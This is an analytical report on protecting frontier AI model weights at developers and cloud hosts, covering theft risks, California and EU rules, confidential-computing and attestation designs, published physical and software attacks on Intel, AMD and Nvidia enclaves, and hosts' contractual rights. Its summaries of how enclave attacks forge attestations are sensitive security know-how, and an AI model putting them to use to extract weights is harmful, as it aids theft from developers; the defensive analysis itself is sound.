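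RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. Someone who stole the technique before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, even though the theft would not have given them a working model.

A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method, but can use stolen weights almost at once. A criminal gang would therefore probably prefer the weights, while a state with its own AI companies might prefer the methods. Weights and methods both lose value over time, and a method can become nearly worthless within weeks if another company discovers it independently.

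Many of the defences that work for weights fail for methods. RAND's SL2 keeps weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out many kinds of attack. Methods are on laptops, in shared documents and chat messages, and in researchers' heads. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call, which a cap on outgoing data would not prevent. The 20 experts who took part rated human spying and careless staff as serious routes for attackers at every level, from amateurs to states.

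RAND's main remedy is to divide the research so that few people know all of it. At the lower security levels, a developer shares sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, no one may work in more than one of the most secret areas, travel is restricted, and some staff may have to live on site. These rules would be very hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the extra security justified the loss of productivity.

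The known thefts fit this account. As far as anyone has reported, neither the hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging system nor Linwei Ding at Google took any weights. Better guards at a training site would not have stopped either of them. So the argument that a developer's best secrets never reach the clouds supports spending on internal security generally, with only part of the money going to the cluster.

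Some methods do reach the host along with the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include ways of running a model faster and more cheaply among the insights worth protecting, and a host that operates the model may need the software that implements them. They also note that the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A theft from Bedrock could therefore expose part of OpenAI's research as well as the model, though probably little about how to train the next one.

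### What the law says about unreleased weights

California and the European Union both single out unreleased weights in their rules for AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The Act sets no minimum level of protection.

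It also doesn't say whether the weights of a model on sale count as unreleased. In everyday language OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so a developer could argue that the duty ended then. But customers got access to the model without receiving its weights, so the weights literally remained unreleased. The Act has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others. Legislators could have exempted models on sale by referring to the weights of models that a developer has not deployed. The broader reading, which would cover the copies at Amazon and Microsoft, seems more natural, but a developer that preferred the narrower one could leave its hosts out of the framework.

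SB 53 has a separate incident-reporting rule that applies to any frontier model's weights, but it counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed as a result. The rule would not require a report if a spy copied Claude's weights from a cloud host and no one was hurt.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is clearer. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed it. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories promise to protect the weights throughout the model's life, until they securely delete them or let anyone download them. Selling access through a cloud does neither, so the promise covers served copies. The detailed measures for "unreleased" weights include a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and a developer with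 a model on Bedrock would need Amazon's help to compile it.

The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If open models catch up in about four months, a served model could lose the code's protection with most of a year left on sale. That makes sense if stealing the model would give criminals nothing they can't already get. If the model has dangerous skills, a lot depends on whether the developer compares overall performance or the particular skill that could cause harm.

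Signatories also agree to report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it. If the weights are stolen from a host, reporting depends on the host noticing the theft and telling the developer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google made promises under the code as developers of their own models, and it's much less clear that those promises cover the models they host for others.

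### Weeks of secrecy

One objection is that most unreleased models are released before long. Astra went to outside clouds about five weeks after its first published results, and Mythos Preview reached some outside users in less than six weeks. A thief who fails to get into the cluster in August can try a host in September and take much the same weights. For these models, securing the cluster only delays a thief, which might not matter to a patient criminal gang.

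A delay can still matter a great deal if defenders use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to its launch partners and then to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. If someone had stolen the model in early March, attackers would have been searching for the same flaws before most of those organisations had started. Once defenders have fixed the flaws, a copy stolen from a host in May does less harm.

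The developer also nearly always has an unreleased model that is newer than the one on sale. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for at least 33 days before releasing it, and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that. If it had the second model for only 33 days before release, it still held a better model than any cloud host for 44% of the time between the two releases. The share was probably higher, because the mathematics model was already at work when Astra came out. An intruder who could stay in the cluster would get each new model weeks before anyone could steal it from a cloud, and would also see the models that never went on sale.

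The value of a few weeks' head start depends on how fast AI research is moving. In 2026 a rival that got a model five weeks early would have gained a modest lead. If the Task Force is right about automated research, the rival could immediately use the stolen model to build a better one, and five weeks might be enough to finish it. Developers may also hold back their best models for longer, either because the models fail safety tests, as GPT-6.1 did, or because they are more valuable for research than as products. If a developer held a model back for a year, its own security would have to protect the model for that whole year.

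## Whether a cloud operator can be locked out of the weights it runs

Once a developer has given a model to cloud providers, the safety of the weights depends partly on people the developer doesn't employ. Confidential computing is supposed to reduce that dependence by using hardware to stop the host from reading the weights. If this worked completely, the dishonest executive in Habryka's argument could take over a whole data centre and still get only an encrypted file. By late 2026 all three hyperscalers sold some form of confidential computing, but they had published much less about how they protect the frontier models they serve themselves.

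### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic set out a full design in June 2025. They assumed an attacker controls every machine, network and storage system involved except the inside of one protected environment, called an enclave. Even the machine's operating system can't read an enclave's memory, and the usual debugging tools don't work inside it.

The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the host. The host can then keep the file in ordinary cloud storage, because nobody can use it without the key. A thief could still take the file and later steal the key or break the encryption. This is a serious risk for secrets that must last for decades, but less so for a model that free alternatives may match within months.

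To serve the model, the host starts a program inside an enclave. The program can load and run any model, contains no secrets of its own, and communicates with the outside through a single narrow channel. The hardware computes fingerprints of the program and the software underneath it. Each fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character. The hardware then produces an attestation, which is a signed statement containing the fingerprints.

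The program sends the attestation to a key service, which holds the key to the weights. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprints belong to an approved program. If both checks pass, it releases the key, and the program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and starts answering requests. The attestation also includes a one-time public key that the program has just generated, which the key service uses to encrypt its reply. The host carries the reply over its network but can't read it. Replaying an old attestation doesn't help a thief either, because only the program that made it can decrypt the reply.

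A fingerprint proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the developer and the host to be able to read the source code and check that the compiled program matches it. Ideally, both compile the code separately and compare the results. If the host alone compiles it, the developer can't rule out an extra function that reveals the weights. An attacker could also run an old approved version with a known flaw and receive the key, so the key service has to stop accepting a version once someone finds a flaw in it.

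### Who holds the key

The easiest place to keep the decryption key is the host's own key service, which usually supports enclaves already. But the host then has access to both the encrypted weights and the key, and only its own software rules prevent it from decrypting them. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account at the host could change those rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the enclave's protection can't be assured if someone other than the developer controls the key service and only software rules secure it.

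A developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, perhaps at a different cloud company. The host then can't change the rules, but the developer has to build a very secure service, connect it to the host over an outside network, and check attestations correctly, which is hard. An outage of this one service would presumably stop the host from starting new copies of the model.

The key service can also run inside the enclave, so the key never leaves it. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so one has to stay on all the time to hold the key in memory.

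For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This would suit a model with a few approved users, but it works poorly for a marketplace, where the host starts new copies whenever demand rises and each copy needs the key.

### Protecting the accelerator as well as the processor

Enclaves were first built for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a server. Most of a language model's computation runs on accelerators, which are separate chips. An enclave on the CPU does little to protect the weights if someone can read them from the accelerator's memory.

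Some accelerators have the protection built in. They receive encrypted weights, decrypt them in their own isolated memory, encrypt whatever they send out and produce their own attestation. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can get the key, so the CPU passes along data it can't read. Otherwise, an enclave on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, which gives an attacker a second place to look for readable weights. Both versions depend on the accelerator's hardware, firmware and drivers having no serious flaws. A frontier model also runs on many accelerators at once, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of the links between them out of their paper.

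An ordinary accelerator can be attached to an enclave on the CPU, so that only software in the enclave can use it. The weights then cross the connection between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this "is not airtight", and that the accelerator still needs isolated, encrypted memory and a way to turn off its debugging tools. A simple way to attach the accelerator is to treat the whole virtual machine as the enclave. The enclave then contains an entire operating system, and a flaw anywhere in it could expose the weights.

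The table shows what was publicly known about the main accelerators in early 2026, mostly from a survey by Jang.

| Accelerator | Confidential computing on the chip | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Yes, since 2023 | Access rules protect its memory, which isn't encrypted while in use; some metadata is readable |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes, and it encrypts traffic between GPUs | Isolation depends on an enclave on the CPU |
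| AMD Instinct | No, but it can have an encrypted link to an enclave on the CPU | Depends on the CPU and the link |
| Google TPU | No | Checks its software at start-up, but has no documented memory encryption |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | None documented | Amazon isolates the whole machine instead |

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the CPU both to isolate their memory and to verify their code. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor could therefore weaken the protection on an Nvidia chip. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can block the host's access on their own, whatever software the host runs.

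They also describe a weakness that no current product addresses. An attacker might combine several approved operations in a way that leaks the weights. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, leaves the CPU out of the trusted hardware and has the accelerator's firmware attest to the order of the tasks. Alternatively, a developer could limit the accelerator to a few large operations, after checking that no combination of them leaks anything. That would not need the chip maker's help, but it would make the software harder to write.

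RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models at SL4 and SL5, on three conditions that Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat. The enclave must resist physical attack. The key to the weights must be generated inside the enclave and stay there. The code in the enclave must be fixed in advance, audited and signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret the second condition as requiring the key service to run inside the enclave, which rules out using the host's key service, a more convenient option. No commercial product clearly meets the first condition, because chip makers exclude physical attacks from their enclaves' security guarantees.

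### What Amazon promises about Bedrock

Amazon has published the most about keeping its own staff out of customers' virtual machines. It promises in its service terms that the Nitro System gives its operators no way to log in to those machines, and NCC Group reviewed Nitro in 2023.

Bedrock now has a similar design. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (2025) introduced the Mantle inference engine two and a half years after that review. According to AWS, Mantle has no tools for logging in to its machines, not even the consoles engineers normally use for repairs. Staff manage the machines through automated systems that install only validly signed software. The parts that handle weights must also produce an attestation.

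In August 2026, AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* stated that every Bedrock model runs on Mantle and benefits from this design. Those models include some very sensitive ones, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which LiteLLM's programming guide *Amazon Bedrock Mantle* lists, and GPT-6 Astra, which arrived on Bedrock in September. By late November, AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* still described Mantle as the engine behind both ways of calling a model, but no longer included the note about operator access. That edit isn't good evidence that Amazon changed the machines.

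Amazon's promise covers customers' data, but much of the design should also protect weights, since a technician who can't log in can't copy either. This supports Kasten's picture of a locked-down environment.

Amazon could keep a customer's prompts private and still lose the weights. A prompt reaches Mantle encrypted and may be gone within seconds, but the weights spend months in storage outside Mantle, where their safety depends on who can use the key that decrypts them. AWS doesn't say in its description of Mantle who holds that key, who checks the attestations or whether a model developer can see them. Conversely, Amazon's staff may read a customer's flagged traffic during a misuse review without getting any access to the weights.

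An attacker might also reach the weights through the automated systems that manage Mantle. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even when operators can't log in to a machine, a cloud company usually has administrative controls that can copy the machine or change its security rules. On Mantle, someone who could get a malicious update approved and signed might be more dangerous than someone with physical access to the servers.

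Anthropic may have a clearer promise against operator access to its weights on Claude Platform on AWS than on Bedrock. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, so when that service runs on Amazon's machines, Anthropic is Amazon's customer and its weights are customer data. Nitro's rule against operator access should cover them directly. On Bedrock, Amazon owns the accounts that hold the model, and the customer is whoever sends the prompts.

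### Google and Microsoft

Google rents out virtual machines with confidential computing on the CPU, and some that extend it to Nvidia GPUs. Its own TPUs didn't support confidential computing in October 2025, when a Google representative told Jang that the company might add the feature to its plans if demand grew. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, had listed TPUs with this capability as part of its highest level of security, meant for the most dangerous models.

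The lack of confidential computing matters less for Gemini than for Claude. Google already owns the Gemini weights, so the feature would mainly protect them from dishonest employees and intruders. Anthropic also runs models on TPUs, where the feature would help keep Claude's weights from Google, which builds competing models.

Microsoft has sold confidential virtual machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs since 2024. The GB300s that reportedly run the newer version of Claude on Foundry belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which also supports confidential computing on the chip. But the choice of chip doesn't show whether Microsoft or Anthropic uses this feature to serve Claude, because an operator has to switch it on, connect it to a key service and accept some overhead.

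Confidential computing may not have been a routine way to protect weights in 2025. That year, Irregular called it "an emerging security mechanism" for weights when announcing its paper with Anthropic. Both companies had good reason to mention a working system if one existed, although Anthropic might have kept it quiet for security reasons. Anthropic has also had well over a year since then to build one.

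### Cheap attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that make Habryka's scenario of an executive tampering with a server more plausible, at least for servers with Intel and AMD processors. Each attack uses a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The table also includes a software attack from 2026.

| Attack | Published | Protection it defeated | Cost of equipment |
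|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel and AMD enclaves on servers with older memory (DDR4) | Under 50 euros |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Intel enclaves on servers with older memory | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel and AMD enclaves on servers with current memory (DDR5), and Nvidia's attestation | Under $1,000 |
| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan | May 2026 | The secret behind the processor's attestations | None |

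Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that leaves no trace. KU Leuven said the necessary access could come from data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put the cost of equipment for the two attacks at between $50 and $1,000.

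TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for a cloud host, because it works on current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret that an Intel machine uses to prove it is genuine. The machine's status was fully up to date. With the secret, they could sign false attestations on any processor, including one with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer, while the work ran unprotected. Defences can no longer rely on the equipment for this kind of attack being expensive, although earlier researchers had put its cost at around $170,000.

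During inference the weights are in the accelerator's own memory, which is usually in the same package as the chip and much harder to reach than a server's main memory. None of the three teams that carried out the attacks reported reading it. False attestations are the bigger danger, because a key service that accepts one will send the key to an unprotected machine. The thief can then decrypt the stored weights without touching an accelerator.

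The software attack could have a similar result on older AMD servers. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which an EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation key. An attacker with enough control of such a server presumably wouldn't have to enter the building. The paper covers only the Milan generation, which a host could stop using for model weights.

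### How the chip makers replied

The chip makers had not promised to stop any of the physical attacks. In reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it would not list the problem in the public register of security flaws, and advised users to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. It also said that a feature on its newer server processors gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no fix. Nvidia said that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

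The companies leave the weakness in place for performance reasons. Their memory encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled text, so an observer can tell when the data there repeats. Intel's early enclaves used stronger encryption, but only on small amounts of memory. Today's servers need to protect terabytes, and the stronger method would slow them down a lot. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to vouch for their own machines, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic.

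Security experts disagreed about how much of a failure it was that secure enclaves could be broken with physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, wrote that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to handle. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's blog, thought their main benefit was protection from malicious software on the same machine, and that resisting a physical attacker would require tamper-proof casing like that of hardware security modules. Both are partly right about model weights, because enclaves can stop a hacker who has taken over the operating system but do much less against a cloud operator willing to open its own servers.

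Sellers have not always made this limit clear. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) reported Nvidia's claim that its technology protects against cloud providers and anyone else with physical access to the servers. He also listed Anthropic among the companies that had made misleading statements, because it wrote that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". That seems unfair if he took the phrase from Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, where it is one of RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 rather than a claim about any product.

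### What the attacks mean for a large cloud

Goodin also reported that physical security at Amazon, Microsoft and Google is extremely robust, which makes an attack like TEE.fail much harder there. An outsider would have to get into a guarded building, open the right server and control its operating system. These companies probably stop nearly everyone who might try this, but guards don't protect against an attack ordered by the host's own management. Goodin raised the related possibility that a government could legally compel a cloud company to attack its own enclaves.

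Researchers have suggested that a key service should check where a machine is as well as what it runs. Daniel Genkin, who worked on WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user can't tell whether a server is in a reputable data centre or an attacker's basement. One remedy is a list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings, and several blockchain services have started introducing such checks. Intel says the owner of a group of machines can already prove which ones it controls.

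Suppose a developer approves 5,000 processors in Amazon's data centres. A criminal who bought a server and recovered its secret could no longer get the key, because that server isn't on the list. An Amazon employee with access to one of the 5,000 still could. The list therefore excludes a very large number of possible attackers, but it does not stop the host.

Amazon's Nitro wasn't among the systems the three teams reported breaking. That may mean it resists such attacks, or only that researchers can't buy one and take it apart. HD Moore, a security researcher Goodin interviewed, suggested that custom designs like Nitro and Google's Titanium are the better option for companies that can afford them. The developer would then have to rely on hardware that few people outside the host can examine.

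### Nvidia's design for models on customers' machines

Nvidia has published the most complete commercial example of how to keep a host from accessing the weights. It is a reference architecture, a tested plan that other companies can follow, for developers who want to run proprietary models on machines that a customer controls. For example, a bank could run a frontier model in its own data centre without being able to copy it, and the developer wouldn't see the bank's prompts.

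It follows much the same steps as the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The model arrives fully encrypted. The hardware and software produce evidence that nobody has altered them, and a key-release service checks that evidence before the weights become readable in protected memory. The bank decides which data goes in, where the answers go and what anyone may log. Nvidia describes one version with components from the software companies Canonical and Fortanix. It also has a version for containers, the standard packages in which most cloud software now runs. The container version has an open-source implementation and one based on Red Hat's products.

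Nvidia says the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code". That is true only if the developer runs the key-release service or chooses someone other than the bank to run it. This arrangement is an improvement on a marketplace, where the developer may have no say in when a machine gets the key. The developer could also refuse the key to a machine that failed a check, or to every machine at a site it no longer trusted.

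The bank still houses the machines and employs staff who can open them. Nvidia's design uses the kind of hardware that TEE.fail affected, so a determined, skilled customer might be able to obtain the key with a false attestation. A separate key-release service also doesn't meet the strict condition that the key never leaves the enclave. The plan therefore probably offers good protection against a curious employee or a hacker who gets into the bank's network, but it doesn't meet RAND's conditions for SL4 or SL5. Publishing the plan also doesn't show that any developer has delivered a frontier model this way.

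### When the host makes the chip and holds the key

Who a developer has to trust depends on who does each job. The table compares a model running on Amazon's own chips through Bedrock with one running in a customer's building under Nvidia's plan. Some entries are inferences from the designs.

| Job | Bedrock on Amazon's chips | Nvidia's plan in a customer's building |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the accelerator | Amazon | Nvidia |
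| Isolates the machine | Amazon | The CPU's maker and Nvidia |
| Signs the attestation | Amazon | The CPU's maker and Nvidia |
| Runs the key service | Probably Amazon | The developer, or a company it chooses |
| Builds the inference program | Amazon | The developer |
| Controls the building | Amazon | The customer |

On Bedrock, an attestation is Amazon's statement that its own hardware is running software it approved. This is still useful at a company with so many employees, because no single technician, administrator or stolen password should be enough to get the weights. If signing an update takes approval from several teams, a thief would have to corrupt or deceive all of them. But attestation does not stop Amazon itself, because a senior executive who controlled those teams could have them approve a program that copies the weights.

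Dividing the jobs between companies can greatly lower the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thief has a 3% chance each year of finding a willing insider at the host, and the same chance at a separate company that runs the key service. If a theft needs both insiders, and finding one doesn't make it easier to find the other, the thief's yearly chance of finding both is 0.09%, compared with 3% if the host does every job.

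Physical attacks undo much of this benefit. A host that can produce a false attestation doesn't need an insider at the key service, because the service will accept the attestation and release the key. The chance then rises back towards 3%, and how far it rises depends on how often the host's insider could carry out such an attack unnoticed. The developer might see an unusual request in the key service's records, but a request from an approved machine at a busy time would look much like any other.

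Habryka was therefore right that a host acting deliberately could probably get at weights on most of today's servers, and Kasten was right that this would be much harder for one dishonest employee. Better accelerators could make it harder for the host too. Thiergart and colleagues ask for chips that resist tampering wherever the weights are readable, including in the accelerator's memory. They warn that such features take years to develop and that a developer has to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed. Until such chips exist, a developer that wants to keep out the host as well as the host's employees needs to control who can open the machines. It could use its own guards and locked cages inside the host's building, or a site built for the purpose.

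## What hyperscalers may do with partner models under their contracts

A developer has no reason to lock out a host that has a legal right to use the weights. Microsoft has such a right to OpenAI's models, while other hosts' rights are narrower or undisclosed. These contracts affect how many of a host's staff are allowed to handle the weights, and for how long.

### Five rights and who gets access under each

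A host with the right to store a model may keep the files. If someone else holds the decryption key, the host's storage administrators can still move, back up or delete the files without needing to read the contents.

To serve the model, the host needs software that decrypts the weights. The engineers who write and repair that software, and the people who approve updates to it, so have legitimate access to the systems that hold readable weights. A well-run service may have a few dozen such people, and most would never open the weights in their normal work.

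A host can put a partner's model in its own products without a copy of the weights, because the product team can send requests like any customer. Microsoft began offering Claude in Copilot, its assistant for office work, in September 2025, while Anthropic's models still ran outside Microsoft's environment.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A host can automate it for customers. A bank, for instance, uploads its examples and software adjusts a private copy of the model, without anyone at the host looking at the weights. Amazon introduced this in 2024 for Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But if the host's own researchers are allowed to modify the model, they have to load the weights, change them and save the result many times. Each saved version holds nearly everything in the original, and may have lost some of the developer's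 safety training.

A right to study the model probably gives more people access to it than any other contractual right. Researchers studying a model need flexible tools, whereas RAND calls for staff at SL3 and above to access the weights only through restrictive software. The same researchers may also be building the host's own models, and they will remember what they learned after the host has deleted the files.

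A hyperscaler's right to keep using a model after the partnership ends doesn't initially give more people access, but it lets everyone who already has access keep it for longer. It also means the developer can no longer end the risk from that access by ending the contract.

Suppose 60 engineers have access to a model's weights to serve it, and a right to study the model gives 200 researchers access too. If each person has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, the invented figure used earlier, the yearly chance of at least one theft rises from 0.6% to 2.6%. With all 260 people, the chance over six years is 14%, although the weights would be worth much less to a thief by the end.

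### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft's rights are the best documented. In January 2025, Microsoft said it had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products like Copilot (Microsoft, 2025). The contract ran through 2030, and OpenAI's API was exclusive to Azure.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, which OpenAI (2025) described in more detail. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, were to last through 2030 or until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

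The agreement does not count the weights of the models OpenAI sells as research, so Microsoft's rights to them last longer than its rights to research. OpenAI said the research category also excludes the model architecture, inference code, fine-tuning code and anything related to data-centre hardware and software, and that Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. Microsoft could use these items to run and retrain a model without OpenAI's help.

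Models "intended for internal deployment or research only" do count as research. Lockwood, who summarised the agreement on his website, found the distinction between research and other intellectual property unclear. Weights do not count as research, but a model that OpenAI never sells does, even though it consists mostly of weights. The most natural reading is that Microsoft had rights to those models too, but for a shorter time.

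Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest host, had a claim on some of the models that OpenAI kept for itself. This weakens the argument that a training cluster protects whatever never reaches a marketplace, at least for OpenAI. But a claim on a model doesn't necessarily give Microsoft a copy. OpenAI could have let a few Microsoft researchers work with the model on OpenAI's own machines, which would leave the only copy in the cluster. If it sent Microsoft the files instead, the safety of that copy would depend on Microsoft. The published terms don't specify either method.

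Microsoft can probably also study and modify the models. The agreement freed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and covered the case where it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so. Microsoft could not make much use of OpenAI's technology in a new model without studying or modifying it. Models it built with that intellectual property before anyone declared AGI would be subject to compute thresholds, apparently a ceiling on how much computing it could use. OpenAI said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would hardly have restricted Microsoft at the time.

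The October statement contains little about safeguards. Microsoft's rights cover models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but OpenAI did not define the guardrails or say who decides whether they are appropriate.

### The April 2026 amendment

Early in 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Microsoft still had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. That exclusivity ended on 27 April. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032, and that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud.

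Commercial pressure probably explains the change. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses using other clouds, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

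Exclusivity had also limited how many outside companies served OpenAI's models. Neither company presented it as a security measure, but one outside host is easier to check than several.

Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and OpenAI's products ship there first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. This gives OpenAI a reason to deliver each new model to Microsoft promptly, which could shorten the time the model is only on OpenAI's own machines. However, the published terms don't set a delivery date relative to the model's release.

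The five terms Microsoft listed also don't mention research methods, internal models, the AGI panel or the compute thresholds. The October provisions on these subjects may still apply, or the companies may have dropped them. OpenAI spoke of an "AGI era" when it launched Astra in September, but that does not count as the panel verdict that the October agreement called for. It is unclear whether such a verdict would still end any of Microsoft's rights.

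### Amazon's agreement with OpenAI

The public terms between Amazon and OpenAI mostly cover money and distribution. Index.vn reported on a deal from February 2026 in which Amazon promised OpenAI an investment of up to $50 billion. In the same deal, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to the $38 billion contract it already had with AWS. AWS also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

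None of this specifies what Amazon may do with the weights. Amazon can evidently store and serve them, because it does both on Bedrock. It is very unlikely to have held a licence like Microsoft's while Microsoft's was exclusive. OpenAI has been free to grant Amazon such a licence since April, but the terms made public so far don't include one.

AWS presumably has a contractual right to serve GPT-6 Astra until at least September 2027, since otherwise OpenAI could withdraw a model that AWS has promised customers until then. The companies have not disclosed whether that right would survive a serious dispute, or whether AWS must delete the model files by some deadline afterwards.

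### Anthropic's agreements with three hosts

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 has not settled what its hosts may do with Claude, although it forced the company to publish far more about its business than before. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the filing's 33 exhibits, which include financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, two office leases and a chip lease. Rijo's list contains no separate contract for hosting or reselling Claude.

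Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file. US rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. The hidden terms include chip prices, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and the computing capacity attached to Amazon's.

The known arrangements resemble distribution deals. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, the cloud companies bill customers for Claude, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. The fee was about 16 cents per dollar of sales in 2025, based on an estimate in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A distributor normally needs no right to study or retrain what it sells, so Amazon's and Google's rights to Claude are probably much narrower than Microsoft's rights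 to GPT models. This is an inference made without seeing the contracts.

Amazon may also use Claude in its own products. PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships* quotes a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) passage that mentions reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models already powered Siri and Alexa or soon would. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could send requests to Claude through Bedrock, so the reports don't show that Amazon's product teams have any special access to the weights.

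Microsoft's position differs because Anthropic itself operates the Claude models on Azure's machines. Microsoft needs permission to have the weights in its buildings but may have no right to operate the models.

### The rights that each host is known to have

In the table, "granted" means that the companies have said the host has the right or that the host openly exercises it. "Not public" means that the contract may either grant or forbid the right.

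| Host | Developer | Store | Serve | Modify or fine-tune | Study | Keep using after the partnership ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Granted | Granted | Granted, by inference from the 2025 terms | Granted in 2025, by inference; current scope not public | Not public; the licence runs through 2032 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Granted | Granted | Not public | Not public | Not public |
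| Amazon | Anthropic | Granted | Granted | Not public, apart from customer fine-tuning of one older model | Not public | Not public |
| Google | Anthropic | Granted | Granted | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Granted for the models on Azure's machines | Not public; Anthropic operates them | Not public | Not public | Not public |

No entry is marked "excluded" because none of the published terms forbids a host to use a partner's weights in a particular way, although OpenAI did exclude its consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights. The contracts probably contain such prohibitions, since a careful lawyer for the developer would include them, but customers, regulators and rival developers can't check what they cover.

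The last column is the hardest to fill in, even for Microsoft and OpenAI. If the companies fell out in 2028, Microsoft's licence through 2032 might continue, or it might end with the rest of the agreement. If it runs to term, Microsoft might have to delete the weights in January 2033 or might be free to keep them. Thieves will probably have little interest in the models of 2026 by then, but the licence also covers models OpenAI has yet to train.

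### What the competition regulators found

The FTC has seen more of these contracts than anyone else outside the companies. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over non-public information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The report doesn't cover Microsoft's partnership with Anthropic or Amazon's with OpenAI, which came later.

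FTC staff found that cloud companies that build their own models can get access to intellectual property in their partners' models. They also described embedded engineers and the sharing of performance and financial data. This is direct evidence that some contracts went beyond hosting. But the staff combined or anonymised findings to protect trade secrets, so the finding about intellectual property doesn't show what Amazon's or Google's contracts allow. Microsoft's published licence could account for much of that finding.

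FTC commissioner Ferguson, who became chairman days later, warned against drawing broad conclusions from a study that took less than a year and covered only three partnerships. His caution seems right for security too, because the FTC wasn't auditing who had opened the model weights or where copies had gone. It asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, and information on competition, product releases and oversight rights.

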